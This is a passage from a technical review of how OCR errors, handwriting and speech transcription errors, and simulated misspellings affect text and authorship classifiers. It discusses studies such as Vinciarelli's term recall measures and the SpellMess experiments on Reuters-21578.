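Real scans don't remove every word at the same rate, so dividing by the total cannot undo all the damage. The second step is a power transformation, which raises each relative frequency to a power between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 (the square root). If "wheat" makes up 16 percent of one grain story and 4 percent of another, while "tonnes" makes up 1 percent of the first and is missing from the second, the difference in "wheat" is 12 times the difference in "tonnes". Taking square roots changes the values for "wheat" to 0.4 and 0.2 and those for "tonnes" to 0.1 and 0, so the first difference is only twice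 the second. The transformation thus gives more weight to whether a word occurs at all, relative to how often it occurs. This suits OCR text, since errors can easily reduce a word from six copies to three but rarely remove all six. Murata and colleagues instead used the transformation because word counts bunch up near zero, and it spreads them more symmetrically, as some of their classifiers assume.

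Taking the square root of the word counts only partly corrects for words lost to OCR errors. If 41 percent of a story's words survive, its counts shrink to 0.41 of their original size and their square roots to 0.64, so the story still looks too short. This agrees with the group's finding that power-transforming plain counts helped every classifier, but classification errors still increased as OCR quality fell.

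Both steps together worked very well. At 130 dpi, with only 41 percent of words correct, modified projection distance rose from 78.1 to 91.7 percent. Euclidean distance rose from 44.9 to about 81 percent with relative frequencies, and to about 85 percent with the power transformation as well. The gains were smaller on good scans:

| Classifier at 300 dpi | Plain counts | Plain counts, power-transformed | Relative frequencies | Relative frequencies, power-transformed |
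|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 74.3% | 89.6% | 86.0% | 91.1% |
| Modified projection distance | 93.1% | 95.3% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Linear SVM | 93.3% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 95.3% |

Euclidean distance gained 17 points on scans in which 97 percent of the words were already right. OCR errors cannot have caused a problem that large there, so most of the gain must have come from removing the effect of story length. Much of the fall in the earlier table therefore came from using plain counts, which was already unusual by 2006, when many systems routinely divided by document length. With a power of 0.5, the Mie remedy is exactly the same as taking square roots of the counts and then applying cosine normalisation. The fall in modified projection distance is a better estimate of the effect of OCR errors on a classifier with sensible features. It fell 4.4 points, from 96.1 to 91.7 percent,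 as the share of correct words dropped from 97 to 41 percent.

That estimate holds for an easy task. The five topics are among the largest in Reuters-21578 and have little in common, apart from some overlap between grain and trade. Each had 100 training stories, and random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Zu and colleagues wanted to repeat the test with more categories.

### Categories of style

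Topic classifiers can tell a takeover story from a grain story by their content words. Other classifiers sort texts by how they are written, for instance by author or genre, which Gamon's *Linguistic correlates of style* describes as dealing with the form of expression and not the content. For these, the most useful evidence is often the function words that topic classifiers throw away. *Measuring the Usefulness of Function Words for Authorship Attribution* reports an experiment on twenty novels, with each chapter treated as a separate text. Function words identified the author better than collocations (words that tend to occur together), and they were also better at separating American from British writers.

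Style classifiers look for small differences in the frequency of common words, and OCR errors can obscure them. *Authorship Attribution and Optical Character Recognition Errors* (Juola, Noecker and Ryan, 2012) illustrates the problem with the *Federalist Papers*, the American political essays of 1787–88 whose authorship historians long disputed. James Madison used "the" for 8 to 13 percent of his words and Alexander Hamilton for 7 to 11 percent. If the software misreads a tenth of the occurrences of "the", both figures fall by a tenth, and so does the gap between them. In the Australian newspaper archive that the paper cites, "the" was misread as "tlie" in one article out of eight.

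Noise would be worse if it differed between the texts being compared. The middle of Madison's range for "the" is 10.5 percent, and the middle of Hamilton's is 9. Suppose a scholar compares a scanned essay by Madison with clean samples from both men. If the essay's true rate is 10.5 percent and the software misreads a tenth of its "the"s, the measured rate falls to 9.45 percent, which is closer to Hamilton's.

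Stein, Argamon and Frieder (2006), in *The effect of OCR errors on stylistic text classification*, found that even a relatively high level of OCR errors did not significantly affect the accuracy of style classifiers, according to a summary by Vitman, Kostiuk and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluating the Impact of OCR Quality on Short Texts Classification Task*. Function words are short and appear dozens of times on a page, so a classifier that finds 90 intact copies of "the" instead of 100 can still estimate its frequency well.

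Juola and colleagues later tested authorship classifiers over a wide range of error rates. They used a set of 13 problems that included student essays, Elizabethan plays, French novels and Latin poems, with 264 texts by known authors and 98 to identify. They replaced characters at random, at rates from 1 to 20 percent. One classifier compared the frequencies of character 4-grams, and they set its scores beside those of a word-based classifier from an earlier study. Averaged over the 13 problems, the shares of texts attributed correctly were:

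| Characters replaced | Character 4-grams | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.4% | 49.6% |
| 5% | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 46.0% |
| 20% | 51.8% | 44.4% |

At 20 percent, both classifiers had lost about a tenth of their original accuracy. The 4-grams were better throughout, but they were also better on clean text and did not hold up noticeably better at the highest error rate. (The two classifiers also differed in how they compared a text with an author's other work, so the n-grams may not deserve all the credit.)

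With only 98 test texts spread over 13 problems, a single text can change a score noticeably. For example, another distance measure for 4-gram frequencies scored 63 percent on clean text, 56 percent with 3 percent of characters replaced, and 63 percent again with 4 percent replaced. The errors were also artificial. Juola and colleagues replaced one character with another at random, never turned "h" into "li", and never inserted or deleted a space. To check against real errors, they converted the texts into about 13,500 page images, compressed them to various degrees, and ran commercial OCR software on them. The software misread only 1 to 3 percent of characters, even at high compression. At the three lightest levels of compression, the 4-gram classifier scored between 57 and 59 percent, compared with 58 percent on the original texts.

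Other studies also found that authorship attribution can work despite errors in the text. *Close Only Counts in Horseshoes and... Authorship Attribution?* reports no significant loss in performance when fewer than 15 percent of characters are wrong. *Mind your corpus* mentions a badly prepared collection of Greek epic poems on which attribution worked unexpectedly well.

### Tasks that depend on every word

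Some evidence of style is less robust than function words and n-grams. Gamon's classifier also used features from a full grammatical analysis of each sentence. This requires a program to find the sentence boundaries, split each sentence into words (tokenisation), and label each word as a noun, verb and so on (part-of-speech tagging). Each step uses the output of the one before.

Lopresti, who co-edited the 2007 special issue on noisy text, followed OCR errors through these three steps in a series of studies that began in 2005. The 2004 Mie experiment has a good example of the kind of errors he studied. One story ends with "to the current shareholders of Erskine, the companies said", which became "to the current. shareholders ofF.rskinc, I he companies said" after scanning at 200 dpi.

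The false full stop after "current" may cause a program to end the sentence there. The tokeniser might then keep "ofF.rskinc" as one word or split it at the full stop, and both are wrong. "The" has become "I he", two real words that a tagger will probably label as pronouns. Taggers also use neighbouring words to choose a label, so "companies" may be mislabelled even though the OCR software read it correctly.

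These errors have little effect on a topic classifier, which doesn't use punctuation or function words. They remove "Erskine", a company name that few other stories contain, but leave "shareholders" and "companies". On text with 93 percent of words correct, as here, the linear SVM of Zu and colleagues scored 95.2 percent, compared with 95.6 percent on the originals.

Measuring the damage to the three steps is harder than scoring a classifier. A false full stop turns one sentence into two, so the sentences of the OCR text no longer line up with those of the correct text, and a simple comparison would count everything after that point as wrong. Lopresti used dynamic programming, a technique that finds the best way to match two sequences by first solving smaller versions of the problem. He used it to match sentences, words and characters between the two texts, so he could trace a wrong label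 back to the misread character that caused it. He ran this on a large collection of scanned pages and found that the damage depended on the kind of error and the characters involved. For example, a comma in place of a full stop can merge two sentences, but it makes no difference to a bag of words.

Vitman and colleagues cite experiments in English and German in which even a small drop in OCR quality significantly increased the error rate of part-of-speech tagging, and they contrast this with the finding on style. A tagger has to label every word, so each misread word can cause an error that the rest of the document cannot make up for, whereas a classifier gives the whole document one label and can use all the words that OCR read correctly.

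Taghva's group, which had found no effect of OCR errors on naive Bayes, saw the same difference when it later wrote programs to extract addresses and dates of birth from scanned documents. The programs did well overall, but OCR errors seemed to hurt them. A letter about a mortgage may use the word "mortgage" ten times, but it usually gives the sender's address only once, and a single misread digit makes that address wrong.

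## 2005: lost words and false words

A word-based classifier loses a word when OCR misreads "wheat" as "wbeat", and it also gains a false word when a handwriting recogniser misreads "wheat" as "heat". Vinciarelli, a researcher at the IDIAP institute in Switzerland, compared the two kinds of error in 2005. He ran the same classifiers on clean news stories, on copies with simulated OCR errors, and on copies that a person had written out by hand and a program had transcribed.

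### One set of classifiers for every source

Vinciarelli trained on the 9,603 clean training stories of Reuters-21578 and used only the ten largest topics. Each topic had its own linear SVM, which accepted or rejected a story independently of the other nine, so a story could get several topics or none. His program deleted all non-letter characters, removed function words (about half of all running words), reduced the rest to stems and weighted the counts by tf-idf. The vocabulary came from the 20,000 most frequent words in the training stories.

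He trained on clean text for practical reasons. Clean stories are easy to collect, while text from any one scanner or recogniser is scarce, and a classifier that has adapted to one machine's errors may do badly on another's. If the loss on noisy text was small, one set of classifiers would work for every source.

To simulate OCR, a program changed randomly chosen characters in all 3,299 test stories, at character error rates from 2 to 10 percent. For the handwriting, one person copied out 250 test stories in cursive. Vinciarelli used 50 of them to train the recogniser and kept 200, about 20 for each topic, for the test. The recogniser read one line at a time and chose, from the same list of 20,000 words, the sequence that best fitted both the ink and the word pairs common in Reuters stories. About 4 percent of the words in the test stories, many of them proper names, were not on the list.

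Vinciarelli tested search on the same 200 stories in *Application of Information Retrieval Techniques to Single Writer Documents* (2004) and reported a word error rate of 44.2 percent for the transcripts. In some stories, the recogniser got none of the topical words right. He later wrote in *Indexation de Documents Manuscrits* (2006) that a person cannot read transcripts with error rates near 50 percent, although a classifier can still use them.

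### Where the loss fell

For each topic, the SVM scored every test story, and Vinciarelli ranked the stories by score. If someone reads down the list until they have found 70 percent of the topic's stories, precision at 70 percent recall is the share of the stories they read that belong to the topic.

| | 200 stories | 3,299 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of noise | simulated OCR, handwriting | simulated OCR |
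| Average precision, worst to best version | about 85% to 95% | about 75% to 80% |
| Recall up to which noise did little harm | 70% | 50–60% |
| Precision among the 20 top-ranked stories | about 90% to 95% | about 80% to 95% |

On the 200 stories, a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one set of paired figures is consistently higher than another, found no significant difference between the clean text and any noisy version up to 70 percent recall. With so few stories per topic, the test could easily miss a loss of a few points. Vinciarelli had called the loss "negligible" at a word error rate of about 50 percent in a 2004 conference version of the paper. In 2005 he more cautiously called it acceptable for recall up to 60 or 70 percent, depending on the source.

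Precision dropped beyond that point because noise sent a few stories to the bottom of the ranking. Suppose a topic has 20 stories, 19 of them take the first 19 places, and the last one falls to 100th. Precision is 100 percent at 95 percent recall, but 20 percent at full recall. Long stories were affected least. According to the 2006 article, the stories that fell were generally short and had few words related to their topic, so a few errors were enough to push them down.

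On the full test set, the loss started at a lower recall level. If hardly any of the five-point fall in average precision came from the lower half of the recall range, the upper half lost about ten points. The loss probably started earlier because the topics are rarer in the full set. Each topic had at least a tenth of the 200 stories, whereas corn, the smallest of the ten, has under 2 percent of the full set. A damaged corn story that slides down the full ranking can fall behind many more unrelated stories.

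Vinciarelli had expected errors to hurt classification more than search, and he thought his results confirmed this, especially at high recall. But the difference looks small on the 200 handwritten stories. Average precision over 20 search queries fell from 81 to 71 percent with one standard ranking formula and from 85 to 75 percent with another, and classification also fell by about ten points.

A mail room needs a decision on each letter rather than a ranking, so to test that case Vinciarelli set each topic's threshold at the score where precision and recall were equal on the training stories. On the handwriting and on the simulated OCR text of the full test set, precision held up but recall fell. One would expect this from classifiers that add up word weights, because losing words lowers the scores of a topic's own stories, while garbled strings add nothing to other stories' scores. An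 office with noisy mail could lower the thresholds to recover some of the missed letters.

He also trained the SVMs on stories with the same character error rate as the test stories, and the precision and recall curves were nearly the same as with clean training text. This result is probably a poor guide to real scans. Real OCR software repeats its mistakes, as when the Mie group's software read "pct" as "pet", so a classifier trained on its output can learn them. Random changes seldom produce the same string twice, so a classifier can't learn them.

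### Why the word error rate predicted so little

The noisy versions had word error rates from about 10 to 50 percent, but some versions with very different rates got similar scores. This is partly because the word error rate includes mistakes that cannot affect a bag of words, such as words in the wrong order. Misreading "there" as "these" also has no effect because the program deletes both words, and misreading "yields" as "yield" has none because the stem is the same.

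The word error rate can also understate the damage from OCR errors, which affect short words less often than long ones. If half the words in a text are three-letter function words and half are eight-letter topical words, a character error rate of 5 percent gives a word error rate of 24 percent, but 34 percent of the topical words are lost. Vinciarelli's handwriting recogniser misread short words more often than long ones, so the share of topical words it lost, 40.7 percent, was lower than its word error rate.

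The same problem appeared much later in speech transcripts. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) examines why a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, could detect Alzheimer's disease about as well from error-ridden transcripts as from manual ones. Function words, which carried little information about the disease, made up a large share of the errors, while the most important keywords accounted for only 9 percent.

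### Term recall and term precision

Vinciarelli wanted a measure that ignores harmless errors, so he counted terms, meaning the words left after the program has deleted function words and reduced the rest to stems. Let tf(i) be the number of times term i occurs in the correct text, and tf\*(i) the number of times it occurs in the received text. The number of terms that came through is

M = Σ min( tf(i), tf\*(i) )

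The minimum ensures that extra copies of a word do not count as correct. Three measures follow:

term recall = M / Σ tf(i)

term precision = M / Σ tf\*(i)

term error rate = 1 − term recall

Term recall is the share of the original terms that survive, so it falls with every lost word. Term precision is the share of terms in the received text that were in the original, so it falls only when false words appear.

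An invented story about wheat has ten terms left after preparation: "wheat" three times, "grain" and "tonnes" twice each, and "crop", "export" and "Argentina" once each. OCR software misreads one "wheat", one "grain", one "tonnes" and "crop" as "wbeat", "gra1n", "tormes" and "crep". None of these strings is in the vocabulary, so the classifier receives only the six correct terms. A handwriting recogniser misreads the same four words as "heat", "gain", "terms" and "corp". These are all in the vocabulary, so the classifier receives ten terms, four of them wrong.

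| Version of the story | Term error rate | Term recall | Term precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four words garbled | 4/10 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Four words replaced by real words | 4/10 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% |

The first two columns do not distinguish the two versions, but a linear SVM may treat them quite differently. Losing "grain" lowers the score for the grain topic in both. In the second version, "gain" and "corp" may also raise the score for the wrong topic, because they are common in stories about earnings and takeovers. "Heat" probably isn't tied to any particular topic and does no more harm than "wbeat".

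In the simulated OCR text, term precision was close to 100 percent at every error rate. For the handwriting, it was roughly 77 percent, estimated from figures in the 2004 paper. The clean stories averaged 105.2 terms and the transcripts 80.8, partly because the recogniser tended to split long words into short ones that the program then deleted as function words. The term error rate was 40.7 percent, so an average transcript had about 62 of the 105 correct terms, and its other 18 or so terms were false. The transcripts also contained 3,767 different terms against 2,808 in the clean stories, because the recogniser misread the same word in different ways.

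### Weighting terms by information gain

Term recall counts the loss of "Argentina" as much as the loss of "wheat", although "wheat" is far more useful for identifying the topic. Vinciarelli therefore made a second pair of measures that weight each term by its information gain, IG(i), computed over all topics together.

Information gain recall is Σ min(tf(i), tf\*(i)) · IG(i) divided by Σ tf(i) · IG(i). Information gain precision has the same numerator but is divided by Σ tf\*(i) · IG(i). Suppose the weights in the invented story are 8 for "wheat", 6 for "grain", 5 for "tonnes", 4 for "crop", 2 for "export" and 1 for "Argentina". The weighted term counts add up to 53 for the clean story and 30 for the surviving terms, so information gain recall is 57 percent. If the errors had hit "export" and "Argentina" instead of "wheat" and "grain", it would have been 77 percent, while term recall would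 still have been 60 percent.

False words with high weights lower information gain precision. If the false words "corp", "gain", "terms" and "heat" have weights of 5, 4, 1 and 0, they add 10 to the 30 from the correct words, and precision is 30/40, or 75 percent. False words contributed a substantial part of the information gain in Vinciarelli's handwritten stories, but almost none in the simulated OCR text.

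### Do false words do more harm?

To see which kind of error mattered more, Vinciarelli combined term precision (TP) and term recall (TR) in a single figure:

F = (β² + 1) · TP · TR / (β² · TP + TR)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1. A β below 1 gives more weight to term precision, and a β above 1 gives more to term recall. On the 200 stories, F rose and fell with classification performance only when β was below 1. The same was true when term precision and recall were weighted by information gain. Vinciarelli concluded that false words do more harm than lost ones. He suggested that recognisers meant for classification should reject low-confidence words, which would turn some false words into lost ones.

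The evidence for preferring a β below 1 is thin, because nearly all the false words were in the handwriting. The simulated versions differed from one another only in how many words they had lost. At a character error rate of 10 percent, a seven-letter word has a 48 percent chance of being read correctly, so the worst simulated text probably kept about 48 percent of its terms. The handwriting kept 59 percent, yet it scored lower than the simulated text on every measure. With these estimates, F1 is 0.65 for the worst simulated text and 0.67 for the handwriting, which is the wrong order. Setting β to 0.5 corrects the order, giving 0.82 for the simulated text and 0.73 for the handwriting. The preference may therefore rest on little more than one comparison between a single person's handwriting and a simulation.

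Uneven damage could explain the handwriting's lower score just as well as false words could. Random errors affect stories about equally. If each of a story's 105 terms has a 41 percent chance of being lost, nearly every story of that length will lose between 31 and 50 percent. The recogniser, however, read some stories fairly well and lost every term in others, and the latter would rank lower even if their false words were harmless. Vinciarelli points out that average precision and the breakeven point depend heavily on a topic's lowest-ranked members. Deleting the false words from the transcripts and rerunning the classifiers would have distinguished between the two explanations, but he does not report doing so.

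Vinciarelli's two sources were also extreme cases. The recogniser and the classifier shared one list of words, so the classifier might use any wrong word that wasn't a function word. The simulation changed characters at random, without the regular confusions of real OCR software, and almost every garbled word fell outside the vocabulary. He acknowledges that these confusions are missing but argues that the effect on a classifier is similar, since a misread character rarely makes another real word. That holds better for long words than for short ones. One wrong letter can turn "corn" into 100 strings, about a dozen of which are English words, including "coin", "cord" and "born". For "wheat" there are 125 strings and hardly any words besides "cheat". The Mie group's scans contained real OCR errors, but the group did not count how many were false words.

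In the 2006 article, Vinciarelli named the single writer and the small number of stories as limits of his handwriting experiment. A group at Nantes soon collected a much larger sample with digital pens, which record the path of the tip. In *Categorization of On-Line Handwritten Documents*, Saldarriaga, Morin and Viard-Gaudin (2008) used text from more than 1,500 writers and found no significant loss in classification below a word error rate of 22 percent. This supports Vinciarelli's general result, but 22 percent is only half the error rate of his transcripts, where he found trouble.

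The same group then came closer to testing lost words against false ones. A recogniser usually has several candidates for each word, each with a probability. Adding the runners-up to the text recovers some lost words but also brings in false ones. Peña Saldarriaga, Morin and Viard-Gaudin (2009), in *Un nouveau schéma de pondération pour la catégorisation de documents manuscrits*, tried this on 2,029 handwritten Reuters stories, 404 of them for testing. They weighted each candidate by its probability, so a word read as "exchequer" with probability 0.61 and "exoneration" with 0.22 added 0.61 to the count for "exchequer" and 0.22 to the count for "exoneration".

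The effect of adding candidates depended on how bad the transcripts were. Where the recogniser had about 77 percent of the terms right, accuracy fell as the group added more, so the false words hurt more than the recovered words helped. Where it had lost more than half of the terms, extra candidates raised accuracy by 2.1 percent on average, or about eight of the 404 stories. With 15 candidates per word and the least likely ones cut off, an SVM did better on the bad transcripts than on the good ones treated the same way. However, the recogniser produced the bad transcripts without a word list, so many of the extra candidates were strings like "excheqwr", which a classifier can easily ignore. This gain therefore came with fewer false words than one would expect from the number of candidates.

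Outside topic classification, lost words can do more harm than false ones. In *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019) randomly deleted, replaced or inserted words in transcripts of people describing a picture, which a classifier used to tell patients from healthy speakers. At a rate of 40 percent, deletions cut F1 by more than 10 percent, replacements by 6.3 percent and insertions by 2.8 percent. Deletions also did the most damage in a second set of recordings.

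This order, with deletions more harmful than replacements, would be odd in a bag of words, because a replacement removes a word and also adds a false one. But Balagopalan and colleagues' classifier relied heavily on grammatical structure and on how the speaker linked words together. A deletion breaks a sentence, while a common word in place of the missing one preserves much of its structure. A topic classifier gets no such benefit when "heat" replaces "wheat".

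## 2007: misspelling from none to every word

Vinciarelli's worst transcripts and simulated scans still had about half their words right. Two years later, in *How Much Noise in Text is too Much*, Agarwal, Godbole and colleagues (2007) misspelt up to 100 percent of the words in a document. They also collected real notes, emails and complaints from call centres, where many companies were trying to sort text automatically.

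They had a practical reason to ask how much noise a classifier could tolerate. By their account, cleaning can take up to 80 percent of the time in a text analysis project, and a company could save much of that time if the errors did no harm. But they expected the errors to do harm. In one of their examples, a spam filter has learned to associate "free" and "laptop" with junk mail, but the sender types "tree lap top", which the filter has not learned to associate with spam. Every misspelling also adds a new string to the vocabulary, so the evidence from one word is spread over many features.

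### SpellMess

The group wrote a program called SpellMess that puts typing errors into randomly chosen words in a text. The user sets the share of words to misspell. For each word, the program can insert, delete or double a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, or replace one letter with another. The replacement can come from any of the eight keys surrounding the correct one on the keyboard, and the keys immediately to its left and right are the most likely.

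Agarwal and colleagues show how a Reuters sentence about the merger of two Japanese banks changes as they add noise. At 40 percent noise, "status" becomes "stxtus" and "bank" becomes "babk". At 70 percent, "certain" becomes "certan" and "Japan's" becomes "Jpaan's". At 100 percent, almost every word is misspelled, with errors such as "sta6us", "bxnk" and "analy5sts", but "Sumitomo" and a few short words such as "is" and "of" are intact. A person can still read the sentence without much trouble.

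SpellMess damages long and short words equally often, whereas random OCR errors fall mostly on long ones. In a text where half the words have three letters and half have eight, OCR errors that spoil 40 percent of all words spoil about 55 percent of the eight-letter ones, while SpellMess would spoil 40 percent of them. Since longer words carry most of the information about the topic, 40 percent noise in this experiment is milder than the same rate of OCR errors.

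### Accuracy from 0 to 100 percent

The group misspelt words in stories from the ten-topic and 90-topic versions of Reuters-21578. They trained SVMs on all the words, and naive Bayes classifiers on various numbers of words ranked by information gain. They measured accuracy pooled over all topics.

They ran each test twice, once with clean training stories and once with noise in the training stories as well. These are the SVM results:

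| Words misspelt | 10 topics, clean training | 10 topics, noisy training | 90 topics, clean training | 90 topics, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 85.1% | 86.4% | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| 70% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| 100% | 39.3% | 83.5% | 38.3% | 75.9% |

An SVM trained on text without misspellings lost 1.1 points on the ten topics when 40 percent of the words in the test stories were misspelt, which surprised Agarwal and colleagues. At 70 percent, the loss was still under five points. With every word misspelt, the SVM scored 39.3 percent. A program could score roughly the same by filing every story under earnings, since about four in ten of the test stories are company earnings reports. The group tested in steps of 10 percent but reported only the results for 0, 40, 70 and 100 percent, so it is unclear how much of the drop had already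 happened at 80 or 90 percent.

Naive Bayes trained on clean text behaved much the same, with little or no loss when 40 percent of words were misspelled, a slight loss at 70 percent, and a large loss at 100 percent.

Training on noisy stories prevented the collapse. The SVM scored 83.5 percent on the ten topics even though nearly every word in the training and test sets was misspelled. At 40 percent noise, training on noisy stories made little difference. It raised the score by 1.3 points on the ten topics and lowered it by 0.4 on the 90, and differences that small could reverse in another run.

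Scores fall faster in the 90-topic columns, and the averages probably understate how much faster they fell for the small topics. The 80 smaller topics account for only about a quarter of the topic labels in the test set. If the ten large topics lost as much in the 90-topic test as they did when tested alone, the other 80 must have lost around 7 points at 40 percent noise and 17 at 70 percent to bring the average down that far. With noisy training data and every word misspelt, the same calculation gives a loss of about 30 points. This is a rough estimate, since the two tests used separately trained classifiers, but it suggests that the reassuring result applies to topics with hundreds or thousands of training stories.

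The group repeated both tests on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 Usenet postings spread evenly over 20 discussion groups. The pattern was similar, but accuracy was lower at every level, including on clean text. Reuters stories are easy to classify from a few terms, while the newsgroup postings are unedited and cover more subjects in a wider vocabulary.

### Why repetition protects a topic

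Most of this tolerance comes from the repetition that also protects long documents from OCR errors. Suppose that a telling word such as "wheat" occurs k times in a story, and that each copy is misspelt with probability p, independently of the others. All k copies are wrong with probability p^k, so at least one survives with probability

1 − p^k

| Copies of the word | 40% of words misspelt | 70% of words misspelt | 100% of words misspelt |
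|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 94% | 66% | 0% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% | 0% |

At 40 percent noise, a word that occurs three times is almost always spelled correctly at least once. At 70 percent, this happens about two-thirds of the time. At 100 percent, every occurrence is misspelled, so repetition doesn't help, and the SVM trained on clean text did no better than always guessing the same class.

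At 70 percent the classifier did better than the middle column would suggest, because a story usually has several words that indicate its category. If it has four, each occurring three times, there is a 1.4 percent chance that all four disappear and an 88 percent chance that at least two remain. A classifier that adds up word weights can often classify the story correctly from two.

Independence is a safe assumption here because SpellMess picks words at random. The formula describes how often at least one correctly spelled copy of a word survives. The score can still drop when other copies are lost, because a story with one correctly spelled "wheat" looks less like a grain story than a story with five.

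### How "teh" became evidence

Agarwal and colleagues also ranked the words of the ten-topic training stories by information gain at each level of noise. On clean text the top ten were "lt", "cts", "net", "wheat", "shr", "qtr", "trade", "revs", "tonnes" and "agriculture". Five of these are not dictionary words. "Cts", "shr", "qtr" and "revs" are newswire shorthand for cents, share, quarter and revenues, and "lt" is left over from the code for the angle bracket that Reuters put before a company's ticker symbol. Odd spellings don't hurt a classifier when everyone uses them in the same way, and these are among the most informative words in the collection.

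Six of the ten words stayed on the list up to 70 percent noise:

| Word | Information gain, clean | At 40% noise | At 70% noise | Share kept at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lt | 0.371 | 0.168 | 0.083 | 22% |
| cts | 0.276 | 0.222 | 0.133 | 48% |
| net | 0.199 | 0.146 | 0.078 | 39% |
| wheat | 0.162 | 0.134 | 0.094 | 58% |
| trade | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.088 | 69% |
| tonnes | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 71% |

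"Trade" and "tonnes" kept about 70 percent of their information gain when 70 percent of words were misspelled. Stories on exports or harvests tend to repeat such words, and the formula gives 66 percent for a word that appears three times. "Lt" and "net", which a short earnings report may contain only once or twice, lost far more. The match is loose because information gain does not fall in exact proportion to the number of stories that keep a word, but the results fit the expectation that repeated words keep more of it.

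At 70 percent noise, "teh" had entered the list in fifth place. At 100 percent it was first, with an information gain of 0.104, followed by "cst", "te", "cs", "thhe", "nte", "ctts", "ol", "oli" and "tge". All ten are misspellings of only four words: "the", "cts", "net" and "oil".

A misspelt "the" helps to identify a topic, probably because earnings reports consist mostly of figures, with few full sentences, and so rarely contain the word. A story with "teh" in it is therefore probably about something else. The correct "the" is missing from the clean list, presumably because the program deleted function words, but it would not have recognised "teh" as one.

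Misspellings of short words are useful to a classifier because each word has few of them, so the same ones recur. In the paper's example setting, the five kinds of error are equally likely, so one misspelling in five swaps two neighbouring letters. "The" has only two pairs of letters to swap, so 10 percent of its misspelt copies are "teh". "Wheat" has four pairs, which gives each swapped version 5 percent, and "agriculture" has ten, which gives each 2 percent. "Teh" therefore appears in many stories, and an SVM can learn a weight for it just as it would for a real word, whereas a particular misspelling of "agriculture" may never appear twice.

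This also explains why the small topics do poorly after noisy training. If a topic has 20 training stories with one "wheat" in each, a version that makes up 5 percent of the misspellings will occur about once, which is too little to learn from.

A draft of the paper ranks words in the same way for 20 Newsgroups. "Windows" and "god" ranked highest at 0 and 40 percent noise. At 100 percent, the list included "gdo", "thta" and "cra", misspellings of "god", "that" and "car". The highest-ranked of these misspellings scored lower than the tenth-ranked word on clean text.

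Using fewer features can help or hurt a classifier when the training text is this noisy. In the experiment by Taghva's group on scanned documents, it improved naive Bayes by removing OCR errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that naive Bayes limited to a small number of words did poorly even at 40 percent training noise, but with 5,000 to 10,000 words it could still learn at 70 percent. Dropping the rarest garbled strings helps, but at high noise the evidence for a single word is divided among many variants. A short list has room for only a few of these, and at 100 percent noise ten features represent only four different words.

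### Stories read aloud

Speech recognisers produce false words, which Vinciarelli had argued do more harm than lost words. The group tested this kind of noise on 200 Reuters stories, 20 from each of the ten largest topics. In the published version of the data, *Reuters Transcribed Subset*, three Indian speakers read the stories aloud and a speech recogniser transcribed them (Godbole and Roy, 2008).

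The word error rate was 66.7 percent, and the classifier, which had been trained on clean newswire, was only slightly less accurate than on the original text of the same 200 stories. Each story is worth half a percentage point, so the sample is large enough to rule out a collapse in accuracy but too small to measure a loss of two or three points precisely.

The transcript of the bank merger sentence suggests why so little went wrong. It has 13 errors for the original's 28 words, a rate of 46 percent. Most of the damage is to names. "Japan's" became "chip warns", and "Heiwa Sogo Bank" became "high were so woman". But "merger", "profitable", "financial" and one of the three occurrences of "bank" were transcribed correctly, and those words mark the story as one about corporate takeovers. Names are rare enough that a topic classifier gives most of them little weight.

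The false words in that sentence are mostly harmless too. "Woman" and "high" point to no particular Reuters topic. "Cuts", which the recogniser produced in place of "as a", might suggest interest rates or oil prices, but one such word cannot outweigh "merger" and "bank". The effect is milder than in Vinciarelli's handwriting test, where average precision on a similar set of 200 stories fell by about ten points. The two scores are not directly comparable, since a story that slips down the ranking lowers average precision but may not change accuracy.

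### Call notes, emails and complaints

Errors made by people under time pressure are not random, so the group also tested text from working contact centres. They had three kinds:

- Notes on about 25,000 phone calls to a telecommunications company, typed by the agents right after each call. A typical note includes "BILL NOT RECD" and "DELVERD". Someone had filed each call under one of 7 broad categories and one of 100 narrow ones.
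- About 30,000 emails from customers of a financial services company. The categories ran into the hundreds, because staff invented new ones as complaints came in, and the group kept only the 50 that had more than 100 emails.
- Comments from customer feedback forms at three businesses, nearly 10,000 from each, which staff had sorted by cause of complaint into 10 to 40 categories.

| Text | Categories | Naive Bayes | SVM |
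|---|---|---|---|
| Call notes, broad categories | 7 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Call notes, narrow categories | 100 | 82.6% | not given |
| Customer emails | 50 | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| Feedback, first business | 10 to 40 | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| Feedback, second business | 10 to 40 | 47.9% | 53.0% |
| Feedback, third business | 10 to 40 | 47.6% | 47.8% |

The call notes look like the worst text of the three but gave the best results. Agarwal and colleagues found the emails to be the cleanest, as they had expected, but the emails scored more than 20 points lower than the notes. The number of categories can't explain the order either, since the notes scored higher with 100 categories than the feedback did with 40 or fewer.

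Agents' consistent shorthand is probably part of the reason. An agent who writes "recd" for "received" does so in every note, as do nearby agents. The classifiers were trained on notes from the same call centre, so they could learn "recd" as readily as the Reuters classifiers learned "cts". Agents also describe calls in the company's own terms, which are likely to resemble the category names. Customers don't, and their feedback was often very short and ambiguous, and sometimes abusive.

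The group had no corrected copies of the notes, emails or comments, so they could not run the same classifier on clean and noisy versions as they had with Reuters. Without that comparison, they could not measure how much the misspellings hurt classification. The table shows that text full of errors can be easy to classify and that fairly clean text can be hard. It does not show whether correcting the notes would have raised 88.3 percent to 89 or to 95.

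### Experts who disagreed with themselves

Agarwal and colleagues traced the poor results on customer feedback to the labels. The categories included communication problems, resolution problems and time adherence problems. A complaint from a customer who waited half an hour for an agent, could not understand the agent and then got no answer belongs in all three. Such categories can make sense to a manager but be impossible to tell apart from the text. Many categories also had too few examples to learn from.

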